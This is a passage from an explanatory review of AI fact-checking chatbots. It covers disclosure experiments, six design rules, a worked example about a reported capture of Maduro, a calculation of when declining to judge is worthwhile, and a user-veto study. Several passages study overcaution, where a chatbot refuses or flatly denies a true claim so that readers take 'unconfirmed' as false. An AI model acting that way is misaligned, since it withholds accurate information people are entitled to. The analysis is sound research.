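Participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was, for a total of up to 15 points. They could also spend a token to see the original outlet's logo and headline. After each session they said whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

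| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source people checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions after which people would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust, and on the questionnaire it did so only for lifestyle articles. This drop was statistically significant and also appeared in the comparison with the one-line group. The fall in subscriptions was significant only when the paragraph said that AI had written most of the article. The rates imply that 4 of 18 people would have subscribed in that case, compared with 17 of 34 in the first session.

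Source-checking rose with both kinds of disclosure, but the disclosures may not have caused the increase. The session without disclosures always came first, so people may have checked more later because they had got used to the tokens or begun to wonder about the study's purpose. Twenty-two participants said they had used a token out of interest in the topic, and 19 mentioned trust. Prajod and colleagues would have needed a group that saw no disclosures in any session to separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of order.

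The experiment also did not vary the articles' accuracy, so it can't show whether disclosure made people more selective. It suggests that a short notice, which is all that Article 50 usually requires, reduces trust only a little, but about two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version. Fifteen suggestions for other designs involved a short notice with more information a click away, which might satisfy both those participants and the rest.

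### Six rules for a fact-checking chatbot

The published guidance and the experiments suggest six rules for a chatbot that checks news:

- **Answer from vetted sources.** Models did much better with a curated store of fact-checks than with web search alone.
- **Decline when the evidence is thin.** A model that has found nothing relevant shouldn't give a verdict.
- **Show the evidence beside the verdict.** Few people open links, but most participants read documents that were already on the page.
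- **Match the wording to the confidence.** "Probably false" should mean that such verdicts are usually, but not always, right.
- **Let people contest or veto the verdict.** Community Notes does this by vote. A private chatbot can let the user add evidence and make the final decision.
- **Measure harm to true news as well as false.** A test that contains only false claims rewards a chatbot for doubting everything.

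The Maduro story shows how the rules would work together. Suppose that early on 3 January 2026 someone submits a post reading "US forces have struck Caracas and captured Maduro." A system built on these rules might handle it as follows:

1. It splits the post into two claims, the strike and the capture, because the evidence may support one but not the other.
2. It looks for published fact-checks and finds none. Because the claims concern the past few hours, it must also search a list of vetted news outlets.
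3. It compares the reports with each claim. Suppose several outlets have confirmed the strike but none has confirmed the capture. The system calls the first claim true and declines to judge the second.
4. It shows the relevant sentence from each report next to the verdict, with the time of publication.
5. It words the two answers differently. For the capture, it writes that no outlet on its list had confirmed the news by 4:30 am and that the claim may still be true.
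6. The user objects and adds a link to an official announcement. The system reads the announcement and revises its answer if the new evidence justifies it, but not merely because the user disagrees.
7. Once the outlets confirm the capture, it corrects the saved answer. The developer records that the system had declined to confirm a true claim.

ChatGPT's answer that morning probably went wrong at the second step, and the fifth step is meant to prevent the flat denial that followed.

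### When declining does harm

In this example, the rule about declining conflicts with the rule about protecting true news. The system avoided a wrong verdict on the capture, but readers may take "unconfirmed" to mean "probably false". The chatbot results from He and colleagues make it possible to estimate when declining is worthwhile.

Suppose half the claims are true and a verdict has probability *t* of being right. In the formula below, the first bracket gives the average change in trust for true headlines in their first experiment, and the second gives the change for false ones. If the chatbot always answers, the gap in trust between true and false headlines changes by

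[0.93*t* − 0.96(1 − *t*)] − [−0.78*t* + 0.45(1 − *t*)] = 3.12*t* − 1.41

If the AI always declines, the gap shrinks by 0.14, so answering is better whenever *t* is above about 0.41. Since a coin toss is right half the time, declining would never be worthwhile on these figures.

The second experiment gives a very different result. "Unverifiable" widened the gap by 0.85, while giving a verdict changes it by 3.23*t* − 1.29, where *t* is the probability that the verdict is right. By this estimate, a chatbot should decline to give a verdict when *t* is below about 0.66.

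Neither threshold is precise. The chatbots determined which headlines were "Unverifiable", so readers may have been reacting partly to the headlines. The calculation also leaves out other harms of a wrong verdict, such as a user repeating it to other people. But the difference between 41% and 66% shows that a developer can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing how readers interpret a refusal. Wording such as "this may still be true" might help and would be easy to test.

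### Letting the person decide

Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, studied a tool in which the AI proposes a verdict but only the user can submit one. FYI is a browser extension for articles based on data. It has an automatic check and a chatbot, both running on GPT-4.1, as well as a data table and a charting tool. The study was a *design probe*, meaning the researchers built the tool mainly to observe how people would use it.

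The 22 participants read an article about the film industry containing six planted claims. The data supported three of them, two were misleading, and one could not be settled from the data. For 79 verdicts on these claims, the researchers could compare both the automatic check's result and the participant's judgment with the correct answer.

| Correct answer | Verdicts | Automatic check right | Participant right |
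|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Can't be settled | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 79 | 56 (71%) | 60 (76%) |

These totals imply that participants were right in at least six cases where the AI was wrong, and wrong in at least two where it was right. The veto therefore had a small net benefit, but a difference of four verdicts, from 22 people judging the same six claims, could easily be due to chance.

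The human check was weakest where the AI also did badly. Most of the errors on misleading claims came from one claim that began with a true statistic, that dramas have the highest average ratings, and concluded that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. Both the AI and the participants often accepted it. The simple model assumes that the person and the checker err independently, which is clearly false for a claim like this. Participants were also very confident, averaging 6.35 out of 7 across all their verdicts.

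Nguyen-Truong and colleagues found that 13 people used the AI for a first assessment but made the final decision themselves. People often drew a chart after the automatic check to see whether the data agreed with its verdict. One participant stopped using the automatic check after it gave a wrong verdict, which resembles the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found. People who found charts difficult had to rely on AI tools they trusted less.

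The study had no group that worked without the AI and no group that had to accept its verdicts, so it can't show what the veto added. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because participants were mostly comfortable with charts, had the relevant data in front of them and took about four minutes per verdict. A person who asks Grok about a war video has no such data and may want an answer within a minute.

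The researchers recommend treating AI as a starting point rather than an authority. That seems reasonable for data claims that people can check themselves. For other news, letting people overrule the AI may do harm if they mainly do so to keep their first opinion, as they often did in the datasets Berger and colleagues combined.

### Rules without a direct test

A direct test of a rule would randomly assign people to a fact-checker that follows it or one that doesn't, and include both right and wrong verdicts. The rules on evidence and wording have come closest to being tested this way. Kim and colleagues used this design to test links and hedges, but with trivia and medical questions instead of claims from fact-checkers. Warren and colleagues did use such claims, but had no comparison group without the documents.

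The evidence for using vetted sources comes from tests of models. No experiment covered here compares how a checker limited to vetted sources and one that searches the open web affect readers. The restricted checker should make fewer mistakes about old claims but may leave more new claims unconfirmed, so its overall effect on readers could be better or worse.

The effect of a chatbot declining to judge a headline has also not been tested directly. Researchers could show one group a chatbot's best guess and another group a refusal on the same headlines, then measure belief in the true and false headlines separately. A third group could see a refusal that explains what the chatbot searched and when.

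Testing the rule about contesting verdicts requires at least three groups: people who judge claims alone, people who see the AI's verdict, and people who can also challenge it. Some of the challenges should be mistaken, because a chatbot that accepts every objection would withdraw correct verdicts.

The guidance to measure harm to true news is aimed at developers and auditors, so it helps readers only if someone acts on the results. A company could test whether this helps by using results from both true and false headlines to decide whether to release a new version, then checking whether users become better at telling the two apart.
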